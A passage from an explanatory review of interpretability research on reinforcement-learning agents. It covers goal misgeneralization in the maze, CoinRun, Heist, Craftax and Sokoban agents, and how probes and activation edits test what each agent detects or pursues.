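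Turner repeated the experiment on the networks from the other training settings and got similar results for every agent that takes detours to reach the cheese. The evidence for the 2×2 network was ambiguous because that agent rarely takes them.

When the agent overlooks the cheese in this experiment, it walks past it towards the top right, as the unedited agent does in some mazes. The unedited agent could therefore also be overlooking the cheese in those mazes.

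Turner also looked for a vector that controls the agent's attraction to the corner. He took the activations for a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and subtracted those for the original maze, where walls blocked that path. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, including in some mazes where it had previously stopped short. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

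But subtracting the corner vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner, so this edit could not test whether attraction to the corner causes the agent to ignore the cheese. If weakening the attraction had made the agent collect cheese that it otherwise walked past, that would have been good evidence that it had registered the cheese.

### Belief or motivation?

In their forum post, the researchers described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader asked why they did not call it the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, but there is no obvious reason for it to change the agent's motivation.

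The researchers gave two replies. One was that the channels seem to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. For example, edits to channels 55 and 88 had similar effects, while edits to channel 42 seemed to work only in certain parts of the maze. If so, each channel functions more to trigger a particular kind of cheese-seeking than to record where the cheese is in general.

The other reply was that "motivation" is shorthand for the whole computation that draws the agent towards the cheese, and channel 55 is one step in it. Any motivation, broken down far enough, consists of steps that do not look like motivation on their own, so channel 55 can be part of one even though it only marks a position.

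The reader accepted that motivations consist of simpler operations, but still thought the distinction mattered for control. They argued that in a more capable agent that makes complicated plans, changing a belief would not affect behaviour predictably, whereas changing the agent's values might. The researcher who gave the second reply agreed that editing beliefs would not reliably control such an agent.

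The second reply makes the dispute partly about wording, but the two readings still predict different behaviour for positions that the agent tends to ignore. If activity in the channels is itself the pull towards the cheese, the agent should go to any position the channels mark. If the channels only record where the cheese is, the agent should treat a patched position like real cheese there, and sometimes ignore it. The 40% figure does not help to choose between the readings, because both predict that the agent will often follow the cheese's position when researchers change it in the channels.

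Mini and colleagues patched in activations from mazes with the cheese in the top right or the bottom right. The agent typically went to the top right when the cheese was there in the source maze, but it also went there in most cases when the cheese was in the bottom right. This fits the belief reading better, although the result comes from a set of example mazes and the paper gives no exact count. The motivation reading could still explain the result if the channels are less active when the cheese is in the bottom right, making the pull weaker. The paper does not compare the strength of the activations for the two positions.

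The size of the edits gives some support to the motivation reading. The researchers found that setting an activation in channel 55 to about 5.5 worked better than using its normal value of about 0.6. If the channel only recorded a position, a signal stronger than needed to make that position clear should not matter. But the larger value may be necessary to override the other ten channels, which do not mark the new position. Adding the cheese vector is a fairer test because it strengthens the whole pattern that cheese produces at that layer, and it did not make the agent seek cheese more.

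Channel 55 looks more like a record of the cheese's position than a measure of how strongly the agent pursues it. The agent registers this position, at least in mazes where changing it changes the agent's moves. Whether the agent goes to the cheese seems to depend on how later layers use the position. "From a decoded fact to a claim about the agent's goal" discusses when internal information about a target is evidence of a goal.

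### Directions in the last convolutional layer

A later forum post examined the same network closer to its output. It compared two mazes that differed in a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, the total activation of channel 121 was high when the agent had to go up to reach the cheese and low when it had to go right. Channel 73 behaved similarly for moves to the right, and several other channels also seemed to correspond to directions.

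The author then selected decision squares in 25×25 mazes where channel 73 had a total above 30. When the cheese was in the training region, the path to it led right in 98% of these cases, and the agent went right in all of them. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went right in 98% of cases, but the cheese lay in that direction in only 33%. In the others, going right led to the top right corner.

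In the training mazes, the agent moves toward the cheese, so a channel that tracks the direction of one also tracks the direction of the other. In the new mazes, the two directions can differ, and when they do, channel 73 follows the agent's move. It is therefore better described as pushing the agent to the right than as representing the direction of the cheese. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the decision squares were probably closer to the cheese in the training mazes, and the author did not control for this.

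One experiment tested whether such channels affect behaviour by setting channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares, with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of these mazes, up from 40%. This is good evidence that the channel makes the agent go up, but weaker evidence about why the agent ignores the cheese. An agent that starts in the bottom left rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so removing any upward push would probably help in these mazes, whatever its cause.

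The author suggests that the final layers add up the pushes from many such channels and the agent moves in the direction with the most support. If this is correct, the failure has already happened by the last convolutional layer, since the channels there often point to the corner instead of the cheese. This doesn't show whether the network has lost the position of the cheese by then or still carries it but gives more weight to the corner.

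### When the agent ignores the cheese

Neither the paper nor the forum posts report whether the eleven channels still track the cheese in mazes where the agent ignores it. Knowing this would help distinguish these explanations.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers set an activation in channel 55 to mark a position they chose. The agent sometimes went elsewhere, even though the channel certainly marked that position. So the agent could ignore cheese whose position its channels mark, but the edits don't show that this is what happens when it ignores real cheese.

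There are two ways to interpret the patches from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right. Either the channels tracked the cheese in those mazes and the agent ignored the position the patch gave it, or the channels failed to track the cheese and the patch gave the agent no position. The agent would probably have gone to the top right in both cases.

The channels plausibly track the cheese even when the agent ignores it. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so a channel that responds to cheese near the corner should usually respond to it elsewhere too. But the response might be weaker in some places, and later layers might then fail to use it.

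This would be easy to check. The agent missed the cheese in about 1,500 of the 5,239 runs and reached it in the other 3,700 or so. Researchers could compare how often the highest activation in channel 55 marks the cheese in each group. If it does so much less often in the runs where the agent missed the cheese, the agent may simply be failing to detect it. If the rates are equal, the failure probably occurs in later layers, which may not convert the position of distant cheese into a route, or may compute the route but give more weight to reaching the corner.

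## The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past pits, buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original version, in which the only reward is for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The game generates its levels from random seeds, so an agent can train on as many different levels as its trainers want.

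Because the coin is always at the end of the level, running as far right as possible earns the same reward as seeking the coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) tested which of the two an agent had learned. They trained a feedforward agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary levels, then ran it on new levels with the coin in a random but accessible place. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, sometimes running into the coin on the way.

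A little variation in training mostly prevents this. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels, and the agents ran past the coin less often as that share rose. In their early results, these failures fell to about a third at 2%. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. They placed coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, so these agents had trained on only three coin positions.

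Networks of this kind can learn to find coins, but the agent that runs past the coin was trained differently and may never have learned to detect a coin away from the end wall.

### Making the coin invisible

If an agent does not register the coin, making the coin invisible should not change how often the agent hits it. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin as a baseline in the 2022 version of their paper. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, although they show this only in a graph and don't report the numbers.

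If the coin's visibility was the only difference, the agent's moves must sometimes have depended on the coin's pixels. The agent would then register something about the coin in at least some levels, though possibly much less than its position. For example, a network that tends to jump when something yellow is ahead would hit more coins than one that can't see them, without steering towards them.

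Shah and colleagues repeated the test and got a different result. Their ten trained agents, run for 1,000 episodes each, earned nearly the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible. Shah and colleagues infer that these agents hit coins by chance while running to the end.

The two results are in tension, but they come from different agents. Shah and colleagues' agents had a recurrent memory and were trained with a different algorithm. The measures also differ. Average reward falls when the agent dies, so it could hide a weak attraction to the coin. Equal rewards do not prove that an agent cannot detect coins, because it may detect them without changing its route.

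Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, compared a standard trained agent with a simple program that randomly alternates between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. On 50,000 levels with moved coins, the agent collected 59.13% of the coins and the program 55.50%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap over that many levels, but the agent is also better at surviving, which Armstrong and colleagues think plausibly accounts for all of it. Testing the same agent with an invisible coin gives a better baseline because its other skills stay the same.

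Their main aim was to fix the failure. Their agent recorded images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, but received no reward there. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for getting the coin. A human could then choose between them by looking at one example of each. After 100,000 more training steps on the chosen reward, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins. In one level, it went back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind.

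The extra training was short compared with the standard agent's 200 million steps. This is some reason to think that the network already carried information about coins that it could learn to use, which would help it meet Shah and colleagues' capability condition. However, the ACE agent had a different input, made up of the last two images and a bar showing the last action. Armstrong and colleagues did not examine either agent's activations, and ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it distinguished the coin from the end of the level.

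### What the value estimate responds to

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent's value estimate responds to the coin even if its policy ignores it. They compared the value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, but the estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere.

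They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The value estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually is in training. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, whereas an agent that acted on the value estimate would have stopped there or come back. The policy therefore seems to be something like "move right" regardless of the wall, while the value estimate is highest near it.

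The value estimate is therefore a poor guide to what the policy detects. The result for the coin is also an average, so increases in some images could have cancelled out decreases in others.

### Object detectors in another network

Jacob Hilton and colleagues had already examined the internals of a different CoinRun network in 2020. They trained it for about two billion steps on the original game, where the coin is always at the end of the level. The network has five convolutional layers and no memory, and receives one 64-by-64 image at a time. Since the coin is the only reward, the network's value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will complete the level, with a small discount for delay.

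They did not train a probe on labelled coin positions. They first used attribution, which divides the value estimate among the activations of a layer according to how much each contributes. If A(x) is the layer's activations for image x, and F is the rest of the network up to the value estimate, their method gives

attribution(x) = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The integral averages how sensitive the value estimate is to each activation as all the activations scale up together from zero to their actual values. The attributions for an image add up to F(A(x)) − F(0), the actual estimate minus the one the network would give if the whole layer were zero.

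A layer with 32 channels gives 32 attributions at every position, too many to inspect one by one over a whole episode. The researchers therefore used non-negative matrix factorization. They collected attributions from a few thousand images in a matrix X, with one row per position in each image and one column per channel, and approximated it as

X ≈ UD, with no negative entries in U or D

Each row of D is a direction (a weighted combination of channels), and U gives the strength of each direction at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers first separated the positive and negative parts. Most of the directions were close to single channels.

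To interpret a direction, the researchers looked at the image patches that activated it most. In the third convolutional layer, they found directions for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, and another for the agent or enemies moving right. These labels are based on a few extreme examples. As with the cheese channels, the researchers did not measure how accurately the coin direction locates coins.

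The original game paints two small squares in the top left of the image to show the agent's speed. The coin direction also responds strongly when the square for horizontal speed is white, which means the agent is running right at full speed. Later layers could tell this square from a coin because the speed squares are always in the same place.

Coins never appeared in the left half of the training images, because the agent is always in the centre and the coin was always ahead of it. When researchers move the coin and the agent runs past it, the coin enters that half for the first time. The convolutional layers may still detect it there, but the later layers have separate weights for each position, and the weights for the left half were never trained with coins. The agent could therefore detect a coin it has just passed without this having any useful effect on its moves.

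### A false coin and an invisible buzzsaw

The researchers also looked for unexpected changes in the value estimate. In one case it rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. The error was too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. It suggests that the value estimate responds to coin-like patterns as well as to the true end of the level, though this is only one example and the wall may have contributed.

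For buzzsaws they went further and removed the detector. If v is the buzzsaw direction, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received

a′ = a − (v·a / ‖v‖²) v

in place of the activations a at each position. This deletes whatever part of the activations lies along v. They ran the original and edited networks on 10,000 levels each and counted failures by cause. They also ran the original network in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws.

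| Network and game | Failures from buzzsaws | Failures from left-moving enemies | Failures from right-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The agent hit far more buzzsaws after the edit but was no worse at avoiding enemies. This is good evidence that the network detects buzzsaws and that its policy uses this direction to avoid them.

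But the edit increased buzzsaw failures by only about 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Hilton and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. They repeated the procedure but could not get beyond about 50% blindness without harming the agent's other abilities.

The network might also have another way to detect coins, even if the coin direction is inactive while the agent runs past one. The researchers did not try removing the coin direction. On ordinary levels, removing it might have had little effect, because an agent that runs to the end will usually reach the coin anyway. On levels with moved coins, removing it would show whether the agent relies on that direction for any of the coins it collects.

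### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found these detectors in a network trained on many different levels. When they trained one on only 100 levels, the directions focused on irrelevant background objects, and the value estimate rose smoothly, as if the network had memorized how many steps remained. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data varies enough at that level. CoinRun randomizes the arrangement of objects, and they found interpretable features mainly in the layer that detects objects.

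To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks for each number of levels, and two researchers independently judged how many of eight features in each were interpretable. Averaging over the networks and the researchers gives these figures:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
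| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The trend is clear, but the judgements were subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could partly guess the number of training levels from the value estimates, and they stopped collecting ratings once they thought the trend was clear. They call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". They do not expect diversity alone to be sufficient, because a feature must also be relevant to the task.

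When the coin is always at the end of the level, its surroundings still vary from level to level, so training puts some pressure on the network to learn what a coin looks like. But the coin and the end of the level always appear together, so there is no pressure to represent them separately. The hypothesis therefore predicts features that mix the coin with the wall, or a coin detector that works only near the wall.

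The researchers found the coin direction in Hilton's network on levels where every coin was at the end, so it need not contradict this. They also noticed that attribution cannot reliably divide credit between two things that always occur together. If the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, for example, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for a long wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both methods give the same estimate during training, and they give different estimates only when researchers move the coin.

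### Looking for the coin detector on levels with moved coins

Koch and colleagues tried Hilton's tools on levels with moved coins and described the results in a 2021 forum post. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution for the value estimate. When they computed new directions from these levels, several had coins among their strongest examples, but some of these mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. None of the directions seemed to detect coins regardless of context. Koch and colleagues thought the network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but called the results somewhat inconclusive.

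The diversity hypothesis predicts this result, but Hilton pointed out several problems with the experiment. The network was trained on the original game, while the modified levels came from a later version without the speed squares, so the coin's position was not the only unfamiliar feature of the images. The absence of the squares alone could have disrupted a direction that also responds to them.

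Koch and colleagues had also used the modified levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. The original coin direction might still have received some attribution on those levels, but too little for the factorization to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the modified ones. He also warned that a feature's strongest examples can be misleading, because most of them may contain coins even if the feature gives coins only slight weight.

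Hilton's comments also bear on why the agent runs past the coin. If the coin direction receives less attribution on the modified levels, it may be less active there, which would mean that the network detects the coin less well. It may instead be equally active but affect the value estimate less, which would mean that later layers make less use of it. Hilton thought that both probably contribute, but neither he nor Koch and colleagues reported measurements that separate the two.

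Hilton's network has a direction that responds to coins on ordinary levels. When Koch and colleagues tested the network on the modified levels, it ran past coins just as their own agent did. That makes it a good candidate for probing, but no published study appears to have probed it, or any other CoinRun agent, for the coin's position on levels where the agent passes the coin.

Another suggestion, from a later forum discussion, is to retrain one of these agents until it pursues the coin and examine the network at several points during retraining. If coins in unfamiliar places were decodable from the start and retraining mostly changed the later layers, the original agent probably detected the coins it ran past. If the coin's position became decodable only as the agent began to collect coins, the original agent probably did not detect them.

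## Agents with several possible targets

Heist is a Procgen game, like CoinRun and the cheese mazes, but it gives the agent up to four possible targets, a gem and up to three keys. The agent has to steal the gem from a maze in which coloured locks block the way. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each key opens the lock of its own colour, and the top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent holds. The agent has to open the locks in order, blue before green. According to *EnvGen* (2024), it gets points only for the gem, so the keys are only a means of reaching it.

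A master's student at the University of Cape Town trained an agent on Heist for about 800 million steps. The agent's network, modelled on Hilton's CoinRun network, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The agent learned to collect the blue key, then the green, then the red, and then the gem. The student wanted to know how the network represents which of these objects comes next.

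### Shared channels

The student built a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and one object at the end of an arm. At every step of a run, the student recorded activations for four versions of the image, which differed only in whether the object was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem.

The same channels were active for all four objects, and their average activation depended on the object. Over a run, a channel's four activation curves, one for each object, rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in the layer conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a. If the network had a separate set of channels for each object, like the cheese channels in the maze agent, a different set would have become active in each version.

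These correlations are less informative than they look. The four images differ in only one object and the agent makes the same moves in all of them, so any channel that responds to the agent's position will produce parallel curves. An untrained network would probably produce them too. The steady gap between the curves is better evidence, because it shows that the object's identity changes the overall level of activity. But each image contained only one object, which was also the agent's target, so the level could encode either which object is present or which object the agent is pursuing.

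The student also considered whether each channel might be a mixture of several more specialized features. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at once, can sometimes separate such mixtures. Here, the autoencoder's features also responded to several objects at different levels, which suggests that channels are shared not only because many features are packed into few channels.

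### Does the probe identify the target?

The student then trained linear probes on each layer to predict the current target and the direction to move in.

| Probe accuracy | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

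The student concludes that the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into a movement. The evidence for this order is fairly weak, because direction can be decoded nearly as well from conv3a as from fc2.

Some of the low scores also look like probe failures. Several individual channels in conv1a detect particular objects with over 90% accuracy, so a probe on the whole layer should do much better than 20%. The student attributes the drop at fc3 to compression into the action probabilities and the value estimate, but direction should be easy to decode from the action probabilities because they indicate where the agent will move.

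The 99.3% is high enough to suggest that conv3a represents the agent's target, but the probe could reach it without any information about what the agent is pursuing. A key leaves the maze when the agent collects it, and the agent collects keys in a fixed order. The objects left in the maze therefore determine the label:

target = the first of (blue key, green key, red key, gem) still in the maze

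A probe that detects which keys remain can get every label right. The agent needs that information to play, whether or not any part of the network singles out one object to pursue. On ordinary levels, the first object remaining is almost always the one the agent is pursuing, so even perfect accuracy would not show whether the probe has found the agent's target or the first object remaining.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need runs in which the agent first pursues something other than the blue key. The student built a suitable maze for another purpose. It is shaped like a cross, with one object in each arm and no locks, and the agent collects the blue key first in 93% of runs. Researchers could apply the probe trained on ordinary levels to the opening steps of the runs in which the agent collected another object first. If the probe's output is still "blue", it is detecting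 which keys are present. If the output matches the object the agent then collects, the probe is detecting something closer to the agent's target.

A cleaner design would keep the scenes the same and change what the agent has learned to pursue. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes a small grid world that always contains a blue key, a purple key and a third key of another colour. Training alternates between short phases in which the blue key gives a reward of nearly 1 and the others give 0.1, and phases in which the purple key gives the higher reward. By the end of most phases, the agent's average return under the current rewards was between 0.9 and 0.95.

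Researchers could save the network after a blue phase and again after a purple phase, then run both versions on identical images. If a probe can predict from the activations which colour the network was pursuing, differences between images cannot explain its success. The probe might still rely on incidental differences between the two sets of weights, so it should also work on networks saved after later phases that it wasn't trained on. At the time of the post, the project had produced the alternating agents but had not yet looked for the goal representation inside them.

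### Redirecting the Heist agent

In the cross maze, the student added the same number to every activation in a layer and recorded which object the agent collected first. At conv4a, an offset of +4.8 made the agent collect the green key first in 94% of runs, and an offset of −5.8 made it collect the red key first in 52%. Offsets at conv4a made it collect the gem first in at most 3% of runs, but offsets at conv1a did so in up to 50%.

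One channel in conv4a had an average activation of −12.6 at the start of an episode, with strongly negative values along the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. As the agent collected each object, the values around it jumped to near zero, and the channel's average ended at −0.8. The student's explanation is that a positive offset would therefore make an early stage of the game resemble a later one, in which the blue key is gone and the green one is next.

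The idea that larger offsets imitate later stages fits the green key but not the red one. If it were right, the agent should switch to the red key at a higher positive offset, but at conv4a it switched at a negative one. The student is unsure why. Another possibility is that a flat offset disturbs several computations at once and happens to favour different objects depending on its size. The student found it hard to predict which values would favour which object.

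The offset could help with the probe's ambiguity, because it changes the agent's behaviour without changing the image. Researchers could add it at conv2a, where offsets of about 0.3 are enough to redirect the agent, and apply the target probe at conv3a. They should not probe conv2a itself, because the added constant can directly change the probe's answer there.

In another experiment, the student left the walls and objects in the image unchanged but set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The agent went to the object in the remaining arm every time. When the student shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

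This is good evidence that the agent uses these activations to decide where to go. It also helps to interpret the negative values, which the student describes both as marking places still to visit and as suppressing future objectives. The first description is more likely right, because removing the values keeps the agent away from a place, whereas removing suppression should attract it. But the edit acts on places and has the same effect for every object, so it does not show that the network separately records which object is the target.

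Most of the successful edits to single channels needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. The student warns that these edits, like the offsets, exploit the structure of the weights and may not imitate how the network normally selects a target. The clamping experiment is more convincing because zero is within the normal range, although having zeros in many channels at once may still be unusual. Most results come from one checkpoint of one network. The pattern of negative regions appeared in other checkpoints from the same training run, but the roles of individual channels drifted.

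The unedited agent's behaviour in the cross maze is itself a small failure, because without locks the blue key is useless and the gem is within reach. The agent does walk to the gem on levels without keys, and some channels in its first layer detect gems. It may have learned to value keys, or to follow the order whether or not there are locks. Alternatively, it may not have registered that the locks were missing, because in training a key on the screen meant that there was a lock to open. A probe for whether the path to the gem is open, tested on mazes with keys but no locks, would help to decide between these explanations.

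### Yellow gem or red line

An agent can also detect an object by only one of its properties. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting cases where it had to cross the line to get there. The agent seems to have learned to pursue yellow things instead of lines.

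Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent in this test often could not have seen the red line. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In about half of the levels they sampled, this erased the line completely, while the gem disappeared in only about 20%.

The researchers built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes and objects that stay visible, and trained over 1,000 agents in it. Most of the first 100 still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many of the same agents preferred the line when it was green instead of red.

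The proposed explanation depends on how the image is stored. The network receives three grids of numbers, one each for the amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either grid, and the random seed seems to determine which one it relies on. On a black background, a green line doesn't appear in the red grid. An agent that relies on the red grid will therefore go to the yellow gem, because the gem is the only object it detects. An agent that relies on the green grid detects both objects, and if it prefers the line, it has probably also learned something about shape.

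To test this, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a red line and a green line. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. We would expect this relationship if agents that rely on the green grid overlook red lines.

In another of their experiments, agents trained on a red line against black can only have used the red grid, where a yellow line looks the same as a red one. These agents should therefore have preferred a yellow line to a red gem, but about half went for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this result.

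Even so, the study suggests another explanation for the original failure. An agent that walks past a red line to a yellow gem may do so because it cannot detect the red line, rather than because it values colour over shape. The same agent does detect yellow lines, but it would be misleading to say that it detects "the line", because "yellow line", "line" and "bright patch in the green grid" all describe the same object in training.

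A probe trained on those levels would have the same problem, because it could locate the yellow line whichever property the agent used. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not probe their agents, but researchers could train a probe on yellow lines and then test it on red lines, green lines and yellow gems. If the probe failed to locate red lines in exactly the agents that ignore them, the more likely explanation would be that those agents do not detect red lines.

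Brown and Young trained agents on twelve combinations of shape and colour and found that shape usually had more influence than colour on which new objects an agent pursued, though this varied with the training object. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

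Object size may explain part of the difference from the original result. Each cell is 16 by 16 pixels in Brown and Young's mazes but only two or three pixels wide in the largest of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, which is too small to show much of a shape. Size cannot explain the whole difference, because the shapes were also visible in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes.

### Searching for goals in Craftax

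In *Searching for Goals*, Thomas Bush looked for a representation of the current goal in an agent trained on a more complicated game, Craftax. Craftax is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the agent earns rewards for a long list of achievements. Many achievements have prerequisites. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters that receives a stored sequence of past observations. It was trained for a billion steps.

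Bush trained linear probes to predict four things, listed in a forum version of the study, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*: the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were highly accurate, but so were baseline probes trained on the raw observations. What the agent sees and carries usually makes its next step clear, much as the remaining keys do in Heist. The observation baseline kept Bush from mistaking information about the scene for a representation of the agent's goal.

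Bush also added the probes' directions to the activations, but the agent did not pursue other goals. He concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The results support the weaker claim that these probes found no information about goals beyond what was easy to decode from the observation. The network could still represent a goal nonlinearly, or along a direction that the probes did not learn to use because information about the scene was enough to predict the goal.

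Bush had more success editing the weights. He trained copies of the agent further on a single reward, such as killing cows or making torches, while penalizing changes to the weights. He then copied only the most-changed weights back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original agent perform as well on the new reward as the fully retrained copy. Repeating the training with different seeds changed many of the same weights. When Bush copied over the weights for two rewards, the agent mostly pursued both.

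He interprets these as at least partly retargetable "goal-conditioned reflexes", learned associations between a situation and a response that serves some goal. Training on coal, for instance, might just strengthen whatever already made the agent mine nearby coal. He found no general-purpose, many-step reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal, since each set of weights was specific to one task.

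The evidence for reflexes is indirect. To make a torch, the agent must bring wood and coal to a crafting table. It could do this through a chain of reflexes or by following a plan, and Bush did not test which. The extra training may also have created some of the behaviour instead of revealing a goal that the original agent had. Bush calls the weight experiments inconclusive about whether the agent contains goal information that researchers could edit. His failure to find long-horizon reasoning is weak evidence that the agent has none, because he probed only for the next thing it would do, not for a sequence of later steps.

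## Plans decoded from a Sokoban agent

The Craftax probes predicted only what the agent would do next, and the raw observation predicted that equally well. An agent may carry more information about its later steps in a game that punishes short-sighted moves, such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decoded the routes along which a Sokoban agent would push its boxes during the rest of the episode. They then edited the activations to make it choose other routes.

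### The puzzle and the agent

At each step, the agent moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays still. If it walks into a box, the box moves one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. A box in a corner can never be moved out, and a box against an outer wall can only slide along it.

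In this version, the board has 8 by 8 squares, four boxes and four targets. The agent receives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, −0.01 at every step, and +10 for filling all four targets. A push that earns +1 immediately can also block the way to another box and so prevent the agent from earning the +10. The observation lists what every square contains.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the agent's design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. The DRC is model-free, meaning it has no separate component for simulating the results of possible moves. They used only its behaviour to judge whether it planned. For example, they tested whether it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, and it did.

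The agent that Bush and colleagues studied has three ConvLSTM layers, which are convolutional layers with a memory. Each layer's memory, called its cell state, has 32 channels of 8 by 8 positions, or 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times. If i_t is the processed observation at step t, and s_{t,n} is the state of the layers after n of these passes, then

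s_{t,n} = f(i_t, s_{t,n−1}) for n = 1, 2, 3, starting from s_{t,0} = s_{t−1,3}

All three passes use the same weights, and the memory carries over from one move to the next. After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

### Labelling the squares

Bush and colleagues suspected that the agent would store a plan square by square, and defined two concepts for each square:

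- The approach direction is the side from which the agent will enter the square the next time it does so. If it will enter from the left, the label is LEFT.
- The push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Both concepts also have the label NEVER, for squares that the agent will not enter, or will not push a box off, during the rest of the episode.

A board of nine squares with walls around it is enough to show how this works. The agent starts at the left of the middle row, the box is in the centre, and the target is in the bottom right corner. The quickest solution is right, up, right, down. The first move pushes the box to the right-hand wall, the next two take the agent round to the square above the box, and the last pushes the box down onto the target. Before the first move, the squares have these labels, with the approach direction first and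 the push direction second:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | NEVER, NEVER | DOWN, NEVER | LEFT, NEVER |
| Middle | NEVER, NEVER | LEFT, RIGHT | UP, DOWN |
| Bottom | NEVER, NEVER | NEVER, NEVER | NEVER, NEVER |

The square at the right of the middle row starts empty, but its push label is DOWN because the box will arrive there and the agent will then push it down. After the first move, both labels in the centre change to NEVER because the agent does not return.

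A slower agent might push the box down and then right, which takes six moves. On the same board, the push labels would then be DOWN in the centre and RIGHT in the square below. The labels therefore describe what the agent will do, so researchers can assign them only after the episode has ended.

This makes the concepts different from the position of the cheese or the coin, which is visible in the image. In principle, the starting board determines the labels, because the trained agent always picks its most probable move and the game has no randomness. But working them out requires solving the puzzle and knowing which solution this agent would choose.

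### What the probes found

The researchers trained a linear per-square probe for each layer and concept. Each probe maps 32 activations to five labels, so it has only 160 weights. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. They also trained probes on 3-by-3 patches of activations and baseline probes on the observation.

Most squares are NEVER for both concepts, so they scored the probes by macro F1. Averaging the F1 scores they report for the five labels gives these results:

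| Concept and probe | Observation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
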